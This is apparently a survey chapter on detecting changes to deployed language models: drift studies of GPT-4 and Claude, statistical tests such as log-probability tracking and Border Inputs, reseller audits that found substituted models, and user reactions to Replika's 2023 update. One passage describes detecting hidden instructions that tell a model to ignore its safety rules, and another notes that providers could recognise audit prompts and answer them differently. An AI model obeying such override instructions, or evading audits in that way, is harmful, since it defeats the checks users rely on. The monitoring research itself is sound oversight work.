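Chen and colleagues tried a second task to see whether the pattern held. They asked GPT-4 to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is "happy" if you can reach 1 by repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The researchers ran both tasks with and without asking the model to think step by step.

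| GPT-4's accuracy | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Primes, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

When GPT-4 had to answer straight away, the March and June versions scored fairly close together, and June was slightly better on happy numbers. Most of March's advantage came from writing out the steps.

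Both snapshots had dated names and developers could choose between them, so this was not a silent update. The study shows how much an update can change. When it came out, many users already suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse to save money. OpenAI denied this, and Zaharia confirmed that the paper did not make that accusation.

### Lost capability and changed behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that people had misread the result. A capability is something a model can do if prompted in the right way, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mostly in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and done regularly, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected capabilities to stay about the same between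 versions of a model and behaviour to change a good deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the prime-number test. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "composite", without checking anything. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes and had no factor below 30, so a model couldn't tell from the last digit that it was composite. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the answer they guessed had changed.

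GPT-4's written working from March didn't change their minds. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the model listed every prime it needed to test, up to 139, and then wrote that none of them divided the number, without showing any divisions.

The coding test had a different flaw. The researchers checked whether the model's whole answer would run as a program, and the June version of GPT-4 had begun adding text that was not code. A perfect function with a sentence of explanation above it would fail, because the sentence would stop the program from running. The test therefore counted an attempt to be more helpful as a decline. In the version of the paper that Narayanan and Kapoor read, the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

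The 84% and 51% come from the revised paper, which added 500 composites. March's GPT-4 still did well, which seems to contradict the claim that it was only guessing, but these composites were probably easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have a prime factor below 30. GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. A model that catches such easy cases and calls everything else prime would do well on the revised test but terribly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

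The happy-number results are harder to explain as guessing. The March version of GPT-4 got the exact count right 83.6% of the time when it wrote out its steps, so it could evidently do the calculation. The June version mostly skipped the steps, which fits a change in behaviour but doesn't prove that it could still do the calculation. To find out, a tester would need to prompt the June version in a way that got it to write out its steps, then see whether the score recovered.

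The argument from pre-training holds only if the name still refers to the same pre-trained model. If a provider starts routing requests to a smaller model, users may really lose a capability.

The distinction makes little practical difference to many users. A developer whose software runs GPT-4's code automatically has a broken product either way. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this, and pointed out that people put a lot of work into finding prompts that suit a particular model, which a change in behaviour can undo.

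### A reversal behind an alias

The model behind an alias is meant to change over time, and in 2025 the model behind one alias seems to have changed a lot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT's models respond to people who are becoming delusional. An open model called Kimi K2 played the user in 20-turn conversations. In one, the user has slept two hours and believes that elevators are stopping at whatever floor they think of. Graders scored each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

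In mid-August 2025, the API model gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In early October, it showed far more helpful than harmful behaviour.

The August results came from SpiralBench, a separate benchmark created by Sam Paech, who is also a co-author of the audit. The audit used 14 of SpiralBench's 30 opening messages, so Kirgis and colleagues compared only those 14. The two runs had the same basic design and GPT-5 graded both, but SpiralBench's list of behaviours had nine entries and the audit's had eight.

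The same two projects also tested GPT-4o, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, and its scores were about the same in August and October. If Kimi K2 had started playing the user differently, or the grading had become more lenient, GPT-4o's scores should have changed too. Chance is also unlikely to explain such a large reversal, even with only 14 conversations in each run.

The size of the change is less certain than its direction. The tenfold figure for August relies on GPT-5's grades. Research assistants also graded the October conversations, and their grades averaged 5.05 for helpful and 1.95 for harmful behaviour, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1.

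The update may not have been silent, either. The alias follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant that October to respond better to distress, which is close to what the audit measured. If the alias already pointed to the retrained model when the auditors ran their tests, they measured an improvement that OpenAI announced.

It is also unclear whether ChatGPT users experienced the same reversal, because SpiralBench used only the API. When the auditors tested both channels in October, GPT-4o's harmful score was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the chat window, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. OpenAI's filters, hidden instructions and routing may explain the gap.

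A benchmark score for an alias should include the test date, because the model behind the alias can change. Kirgis and colleagues go further and conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if a model can change this much by the next day. That goes too far, since GPT-4o stayed about the same over the same two months.

### Changes behind a fixed name

A change behind a snapshot is more surprising, because the provider has promised not to change the weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports one that Huang came across while studying how the form of a question affects models' answers to moral dilemmas. Huang tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026 and repeated some of the questions seven weeks later.

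With the reasoning setting on low, the model reasoned before answering on 59% of runs in June and on none in August. Huang then switched to the maximum setting, and the model reasoned on every run, producing about 80% as much reasoning as in June. The model could still reason, but the low setting no longer made it do so. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, this was a change in behaviour.

Some answers also changed with reasoning switched off. The influence of the order in which the options appeared fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091, while the measure comparing questions about approving with questions about opposing stayed at 0.273. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about vets. A single overall bias score could easily have hidden these changes.

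Chance can't plausibly explain the loss of reasoning. The drop in the order effect is less certain because it rests on 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found similar drops. Huang also measured how much answers normally vary by sending identical prompts to other models days or weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time after three to 14 days. Its average position on the dilemmas barely moved, though, so many of a model's individual answers can change without an overall shift in one direction.

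The test itself may also be the cause. Huang sent these questions through Claude's command-line program, which by default adds 17,766 characters of instructions for software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools. Even a stripped-down request includes about 500 extra characters. Huang intercepted the requests and found that only dates and version numbers in this text had changed. These changes seem unlikely to have made the model stop reasoning.

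The most likely explanation is therefore a change in the serving stack. Anthropic describes the effects of such changes as "minor differences". Huang found no notice of any change in this period and could not tell which part of the stack was responsible. Huang's study is the best evidence from 2026 of a silent update behind a fixed name.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a more dramatic change on much weaker evidence. In Liu's experiment, one model answers questions using one of 11 styles of prompt, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o then compares the answer with a standard one. If GPT-4o prefers the new answer, the program uses that style more often, and if not, less often. Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task would carry over to another, and measured this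 with

$$\gamma_{A \to B} = \frac{\lVert w_{A \to B} - w_B \rVert}{\lVert w_B \rVert}$$

where *w* is the list of weights that the program gives the styles. One list comes from training on task B alone and the other from training on task A first and then on B. If the earlier training leaves no trace, the result is zero.

In May 2026, eight runs with the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 averaged 1.176 for moving from text tasks to visual ones. In June, eight more runs with the same snapshot and protocol all gave exactly zero in both directions. Liu called a silent update "the only plausible explanation".

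Exact zeros seem unlikely to come from a judge with no preferences, because the program picks styles at random and even that judge should leave slightly different weights each time. In Liu's baseline test, a judge that chose at random still produced clearly uneven weights. The simplest explanation for the zeros is that the weights never changed, which would happen if GPT-4o's verdicts never reached the program or arrived in a form it couldn't read. GPT-4o also scored zero on everything in a separate accuracy check, and Liu left that result out as a "data artifact". Liu reports odds of less than one in 10,000 that the difference between May and June was chance, but a broken connection would produce the same odds.

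These requests went to OpenAI through a proxy service called api2d. On June 27, Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned. None of the ten runs gave zero, and the averages ranged from 0.9 to 1.3. For a silent update to explain this, OpenAI would have had to change the snapshot and change it back within weeks, or change it for only some customers. A fault in the proxy or in the code that read the verdicts is a simpler explanation. The proxy could also have been supplying a different model under GPT-4o's name.

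GPT-4o may have briefly started wording its verdicts differently, much as its predecessor started adding text to its code in 2023. Liu could check by reading the raw replies from June, if they still exist.

### A month of daily questions

The studies so far mostly compare two dates, which can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) ran the same prompts twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. Five chatbot configurations scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat windows and started a new temporary chat each time.

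The two runs on the same day give a measure of noise. If *v* is a score, the average difference between answers *d* days apart is

$$D(d) = \text{average of } |v_{t+d} - v_t|$$

and *D*(0), the difference between the two runs on one day, shows how much answers vary when no time has passed. For the Claude and Gemini configurations it was 0.27 to 0.39 points. After 25 days the difference had grown to between 0.46 and 0.62. Different chatbots asked on the same day usually differed by more, 0.67 to 0.88 points. For these models, then, waiting almost a month changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot.

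Only part of the modest growth over the month was due to time. The difference rose by 0.08 to 0.20 points after a single day, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day but used the same order for both runs on a given day. Over the rest of the month, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, and some of that could reflect the news, since the chatbots could search the web and the midterm campaign was under way.

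There were exceptions. Two reasoning settings of Claude Opus 5 differed from each other by only 0.38 points, less than either drifted over the month. Mistral's chatbot was noisier from the start. Its scores differed by 0.55 points between tests on the same day and by 0.67 after one day. Over the month the difference rose to about 1.0, mostly in a single jump on September 27, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface. The chatbot's comments became about three times as long, and its average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Mistral had announced the migration but did not say which model the new version's "Think" option used.

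Vasilyev found two other changes that users were unlikely to notice. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of its usual answer, January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and it rated the proposed reforms as less contested. For one day in the middle of this period, it gave January again and its other answers also returned to normal. A model's account of its own training is poor evidence by itself, but here it changed on the same days as the other answers. Anthropic may have been routing some requests to a test candidate, though Vasilyev could not confirm this.

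Opus 5 also became more neutral on five days between September 15 and 21. At the maximum setting, it gave a score of zero to about 14% of the actions, up from 2.5%. It returned to normal on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev picked the five days after seeing the data, which makes it easy to mistake chance for a pattern. But when Vasilyev compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

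The Opus episode shows how testing on only two dates can mislead. If a researcher had tested Opus 5 on two of those 30 days, chosen at random, there is a 69% chance that both would have been normal and the researcher would have seen no change. There is a 29% chance that exactly one would have been unusual, making a temporary shift look like a lasting one.

Longer studies have found similar patterns. Vasilyev cites work by Cen and colleagues (2025), who questioned twelve models almost every day during the 2024 US election season. They found gradual drift and sudden changes, only some of which coincided with known updates.

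### Controls for a repeat test

Researchers first need to measure ordinary variation by asking each question several times on the same day. This variation can be large. In an audit by Makhortykh and colleagues (2024), chatbots' answers to the same prompt differed in accuracy between new chats for up to 53% of the prompts. Researchers should then test on many dates and decide in advance which ones to compare.

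Each chat in a repeated test should start without memory of earlier ones. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 110 people who talked weekly for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered previous sessions. Over that time, the chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. The accumulated memories or changes in what people told it could have caused this without any update.

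Everything else in the test should stay the same, including the wording and order of the questions, the software that sends them, and the settings. If another model does the grading, it should grade the old and new answers together, in mixed order and without dates, so that a change in the grader can't look like a change in the model. Researchers should switch web search off where possible, and otherwise choose questions whose answers the news is unlikely to affect.

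A control model helps to catch problems in the test that the researcher has missed. The audit of ChatGPT used GPT-4o as its control, but OpenAI could have changed GPT-4o too. An open model running on the researcher's own computer is a safer control because nobody else can alter it. If its scores also change, the problem is probably in the test.

Researchers should also save every raw reply, including errors and blanks, and repeat any surprising result through a second route. With the raw replies from June, Liu could have checked whether GPT-4o had returned any usable verdicts.

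A yes-or-no test should include some questions whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no, and a coding test should score the program separately from the text around it. If a score still falls, the researcher should try other prompts and settings before concluding that the model has lost an ability. For example, Huang got Claude to reason again by raising one setting.

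## Statistical tests that detect a hidden change

Comparing a model's moral judgments or arithmetic on two dates takes many questions, and the results can be hard to interpret. A less demanding method doesn't require interpreting the answers. An outsider sends the same short prompts many times, does so again later, and checks whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from an unchanged model. The prompts don't have to relate to the update. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a Llama model on code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia passages.

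### The two-sample question

Statisticians call this a two-sample test. For each prompt *x*, a model gives every possible answer *y* some probability, and all these probabilities together form its distribution. If *P* is the distribution in the first period and *Q* the distribution in the second, the tester wants to know whether

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

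The tester sees only samples, and two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance. The test therefore has to estimate how large a difference chance usually produces. It can raise a false alarm or miss a real change, and its power is the probability that it detects a real change.

Gao and colleagues' test compares a set of answers from a service with a set from a trusted copy of the model, though a tester can also use the service's earlier answers in place of the trusted copy's. The test collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If answers match better within each set than between the sets, the model has probably changed. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test's median power was 77.4%.

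In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one company. All were supposed to run one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published, but 11 gave measurably different answers from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI and said the company had no access to the results before publication.

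### Log-probability tracking

Each of those tests cost less than a dollar, but the cost adds up if they are run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues made hourly testing much cheaper by using log probabilities, which some APIs return for the most likely tokens along with the token the model chose. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so it is 0 for a certainty and increasingly negative for less likely tokens. Log probabilities show how likely the model was to choose each of these tokens, which can't be seen from a single answer.

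The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probability of each candidate. After repeating this several times in each of two periods, the tester averages each token's log probabilities within each period. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 candidates, so a token may be missing from some replies. In that case the researchers give it the lowest value in that reply. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

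$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and *ā* is a token's average log probability in period 1 or 2.

Here is an example with two tokens, three requests in each period and invented numbers:

| Token | First period | Average | Second period | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.68, −0.70, −0.72 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
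| "The" | −1.58, −1.60, −1.62 | −1.60 | −1.29, −1.30, −1.31 | −1.30 | 0.30 |

*S* is (0.20 + 0.30) / 2, or 0.25. To find out whether that is large, the tester pools all six replies and splits them into two groups of three, ignoring their dates. If the model hasn't changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and a shuffled split should often produce an *S* as large as the real one. Of the 20 possible splits, only the real one and the same split with its two groups swapped give 0.25. The other 18 all give less than 0.09.

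The p-value is the share of splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one, here 2 in 20, or 0.10. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, so three requests per period are too few, however large the shift. With ten requests per period, there are 184,756 splits, and an equally clean shift would give a p-value of about 0.00001. In practice, the software tries a random sample of the splits.

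Chauvin and colleagues compared methods on five open models. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or adding random noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
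|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are per endpoint, at GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking leads the algebra questions by so little that their margins of error overlap, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. It also reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, whereas Model Equality Testing required the deletion of half the weights. All the methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

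### Changes on live services

The researchers then watched 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed, so they set a much stricter rule. They compared *S* between consecutive blocks of 24 hourly replies and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

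An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The shift in the invented example would not have counted, and the live study probably missed many subtle changes the method can detect in the laboratory.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The table gives observation time in endpoint-years, so two endpoints watched for six months each count as one endpoint-year.

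| Company | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
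| All | 37 | 0.86 | 42.8 | 189 |

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. This is partly because most of the endpoints ran open models, but those models also changed more often. The companies hosting them had about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year, against about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together. Although the published weights are fixed, a hosting company can quantize them, alter its software or swap in another model.

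OpenAI's count of zero is probably not just luck, because its endpoints would have had about six changes at the average rate. One of these endpoints was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot that Liu suspected of changing in 2026, and it showed no large shift between June and December 2025. These results apply only to the API, and OpenAI updated the models in ChatGPT several times in the same period.

### Border Inputs

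Log-probability tracking works only where the API returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that needs only the model's answers. It uses Border Inputs, prompts for which the model's two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied.

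If two tokens' scores differ by *d* and no other token is close, the first one's probability at temperature *T* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

If the two tokens' scores are exactly tied, each has a 50% probability at any temperature. If an update then raises the first token's score by 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to 99.995%. A prompt that used to produce both answers equally often now almost always produces the same one, and a handful of requests are enough to detect the change.

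The opposite happens when one token is clearly ahead. At a low temperature it wins nearly every time both before and after a small update, so the answers reveal nothing. For two tokens, the paper's general measure of how easy a change is to detect reduces to

$$\text{SNR}^2 = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\delta}{T}\right)^2$$

where *δ* is how far the update moves the gap between the scores. Lowering the temperature makes the second factor larger. In a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at one quarter, so the signal grows without limit. If one token leads, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks even faster than the other factor grows, and the signal falls to zero.

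Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations on the servers can tip a near-tie either way. To find Border Inputs, the researchers send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those whose answers differ. They then record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later checks require only three per prompt. In the laboratory, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only the answers reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

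The researchers searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 companies, and found at least one Border Input on 73% of them using up to 1,000 prompts each. The share rose to 78% with up to 2,000 prompts and with reasoning models that had to think before answering. The researchers chose cheap endpoints, so the share may differ for expensive models, but in an earlier search they also found Border Inputs on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

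To look for changes, they tested 53 endpoints from the earlier search, not those 131, once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. But eight changes in three weeks are too few for a reliable annual rate, and the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds.

One of the eight detections has a documented explanation. According to its public changelog, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights, on January 29, 2026. Two other detections involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues think the other two companies may have done something similar.

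### Tests against a trusted copy

A test that compares a service with its earlier behaviour can't find a fault that was there from the first day. To find such a fault, the tester needs a copy of the model known to be genuine. Gao and colleagues used Meta's published weights as this reference, but their test repeats the same prompts, so a dishonest provider could recognise the pattern and send those requests to the real model.

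*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose queries look like ordinary traffic. The tester takes 100 prompts from real conversations and sends each to the API once. A local copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times. The tester then scores every answer by how highly the local copy ranked its tokens, and finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the API is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that order, so the positions should be spread evenly over the 100 prompts. If they bunch together, the models differ.

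The researchers simulated a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute, and averaged the test's power over every share of requests from none to all. When the substitute was a 4-bit quantized version, the average power was 39% to 64%, depending on the model. With 8-bit versions, which are closer to the original, it was about 5% for two of the three models, no better than the false-alarm rate. For hidden instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules, it was 86% or more. The test works only for open models, since the tester needs the weights.

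### Audits of resellers

Some companies sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the developers' permission, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them with LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

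Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In tests on models the researchers had set up themselves, the program wrongly flagged a genuine one only 3% of the time, so chance can't plausibly explain 11 mismatches.

Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like fraud, since they matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller trying to save money has no obvious reason to make that substitution, and the program may have confused closely related models. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that it doesn't establish what the seller intended.

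Other researchers have made such checks cheaper. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Each model strongly favours certain answers, and these differ enough between models to work as a fingerprint. The full survey cost under $35. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the method wrongly rejected genuine models 7.3% of the time and accepted impostors at the same rate. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of companies offering the same model, and in ten pairs the answers differed by more than the method would normally accept from a single model.

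*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested a similar method on 16 current models. The study compared each model with every other, as if a reseller had swapped them, using five multiple-choice questions asked 50 times each. It did not audit live resellers. For the four models studied in detail, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

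They also tried serving the right model with different settings, which caused many false accusations. An added instruction to answer in lowercase alone made the genuine DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of audits. A customer may reasonably object to a hidden instruction like that, but it isn't the same offence as selling a different model.

### What a detection leaves open

An alarm from a monitoring system doesn't show what caused the change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware provider. New model weights could have triggered the same alarm.

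A detected change may also be too small for users to notice. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged a version of Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, and traced the difference to a missing space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials. One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues found at Chutes also looks superficial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the difference in two versions' answers and the difference in their scores on a coding test (*R*² = 0.392).

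A model can also pass an identity check and still perform badly. The program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but through these resellers the model scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish why.

These tests don't measure safety, so an update that repairs a safeguard and one that breaks it could produce the same *S*. Zhang and colleagues had to run separate tests with harmful requests. Under one type of attack, the resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than Google's, so a researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the risk from the official model.

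A test that raises no alarm is also weak evidence that the model is unchanged. A one-token test can miss a change that only makes long answers shorter. It would probably also have missed the early weeks of Anthropic's routing error in August 2025, when it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, because most likely none of the requests in a block of 24 hourly requests would have gone to the wrong server.

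### Missing records and blocked tests

Researchers can count false alarms and missed changes in the laboratory because they know when they altered the model, but on a live service only the company has that record. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The study's 37 detections therefore remain unconfirmed, and nobody outside the companies can calculate how many real changes it missed.

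Some services may not have a stable version to compare with. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged DeepInfra's copy of the model Kimi K2 at nearly every check, but never flagged the copy run by Moonshot, the model's developer. DeepInfra may have kept changing its setup, or it may have spread requests across different machines the whole time.

Providers can also make the tests harder to run. The simplest way is to withhold log probabilities, which rules out the cheapest and most sensitive method. Another is to set a minimum output length. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though its own API still allowed one. The reason is unknown, but the minimum makes tests that need only one token more expensive.

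Border Inputs work without log probabilities, but they have limits. Amazon's versions of two open reasoning models did not show their reasoning, so the researchers never saw the first token and could not run the test. A provider could also learn to recognise the test prompts and give them consistent answers. Bruckner's questions are easier to disguise because a tester can reword them. Zhu and colleagues' prompts come from real users, but they have not tried their test against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

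## How users notice and experience an update

Users spend hours with a model and use it for things no test covers, though they don't have log probabilities or a trusted copy to compare it with. They also record what they notice in reviews, forum posts and votes, and researchers have begun to match these records to particular updates.

### Reviews of Character AI

Character AI is an app in which people chat with invented characters. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, collected 210,840 Google Play reviews of it from May 2023 to September 2025 and matched each to the app version live when the reviewer posted it. About a quarter of them, 53,927, gave the app one or two stars. For each version *i*, the researchers compared the average rating with that of the version before:

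$$\Delta_i = \bar R_i - \bar R_{i-1}$$

They called a version a "shock" if its average differed by more than 0.3 stars in either direction.

Ratings rose and fell from version to version without a steady trend, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Even so, "worse every update" was among the most common phrases. If every update had made the app worse, average ratings should have kept falling, unless the unhappiest users had stopped writing reviews.

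The negative reviews complained about content filters, forgetful or repetitive characters, failed logins, advertisements, unstable servers and missing features. Many people asked for the old version back. A smaller group wrote about addiction or their mental health. Words expressing anger or sadness were only slightly more common in the negative reviews of shock versions.

A "shock" may be smaller than the word suggests, because 0.3 stars was also about the average change between versions. Chance alone can produce a change that large. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the average ratings of two equally popular versions with 50 reviews each will differ by at least 0.3 stars about a third of the time.

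Munira and Manikonda did not follow individual users, so a lower average could mean that the same people had become less happy or that different people had written reviews. The app version also does not reliably identify the model, which can change without an app update. Some complaints, such as failed logins, may have nothing to do with the model.

### Replika's 2023 update

The effect of an update is easier to see when a company makes one large change on a known date. Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, which many treat as a friend or partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had taken part in it now replied "let's change the subject".

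*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The forums averaged 93 posts a day before the update and 374 after it, and negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. In total, posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same way in early 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season or ordinary complaints about updates probably can't explain the change.

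The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the writer's Replika, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity, the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual.

To test the idea, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion behaved as before, and others read that it had become cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. The table shows how much the users expected to mourn, on a 100-point scale.

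| Imagined update | No option to return | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion behaves as before | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to return helped people whose companion had turned cold, though they still expected to mourn far more than people whose companion hadn't changed. It slightly increased expected mourning in the group with no change, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Replika had offered a similar option to real users on March 24, 2023, when it let those who had joined before February restore their old companions.

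Even an improvement can make a companion seem like someone else. In another experiment, 302 users each imagined one of three situations: no change, a companion that had become better at understanding language, or one that could now talk to thousands of users at once and be in love with hundreds of them. On the measure of identity discontinuity, the unchanged companion scored 18.4, the one with better language 45.7 and the one with many partners 57.2. Expected mourning was 13.9, 21.4 and 40.0 respectively. These experiments measure what people think they would feel, but the Reddit posts suggest some users did feel this way.

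### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

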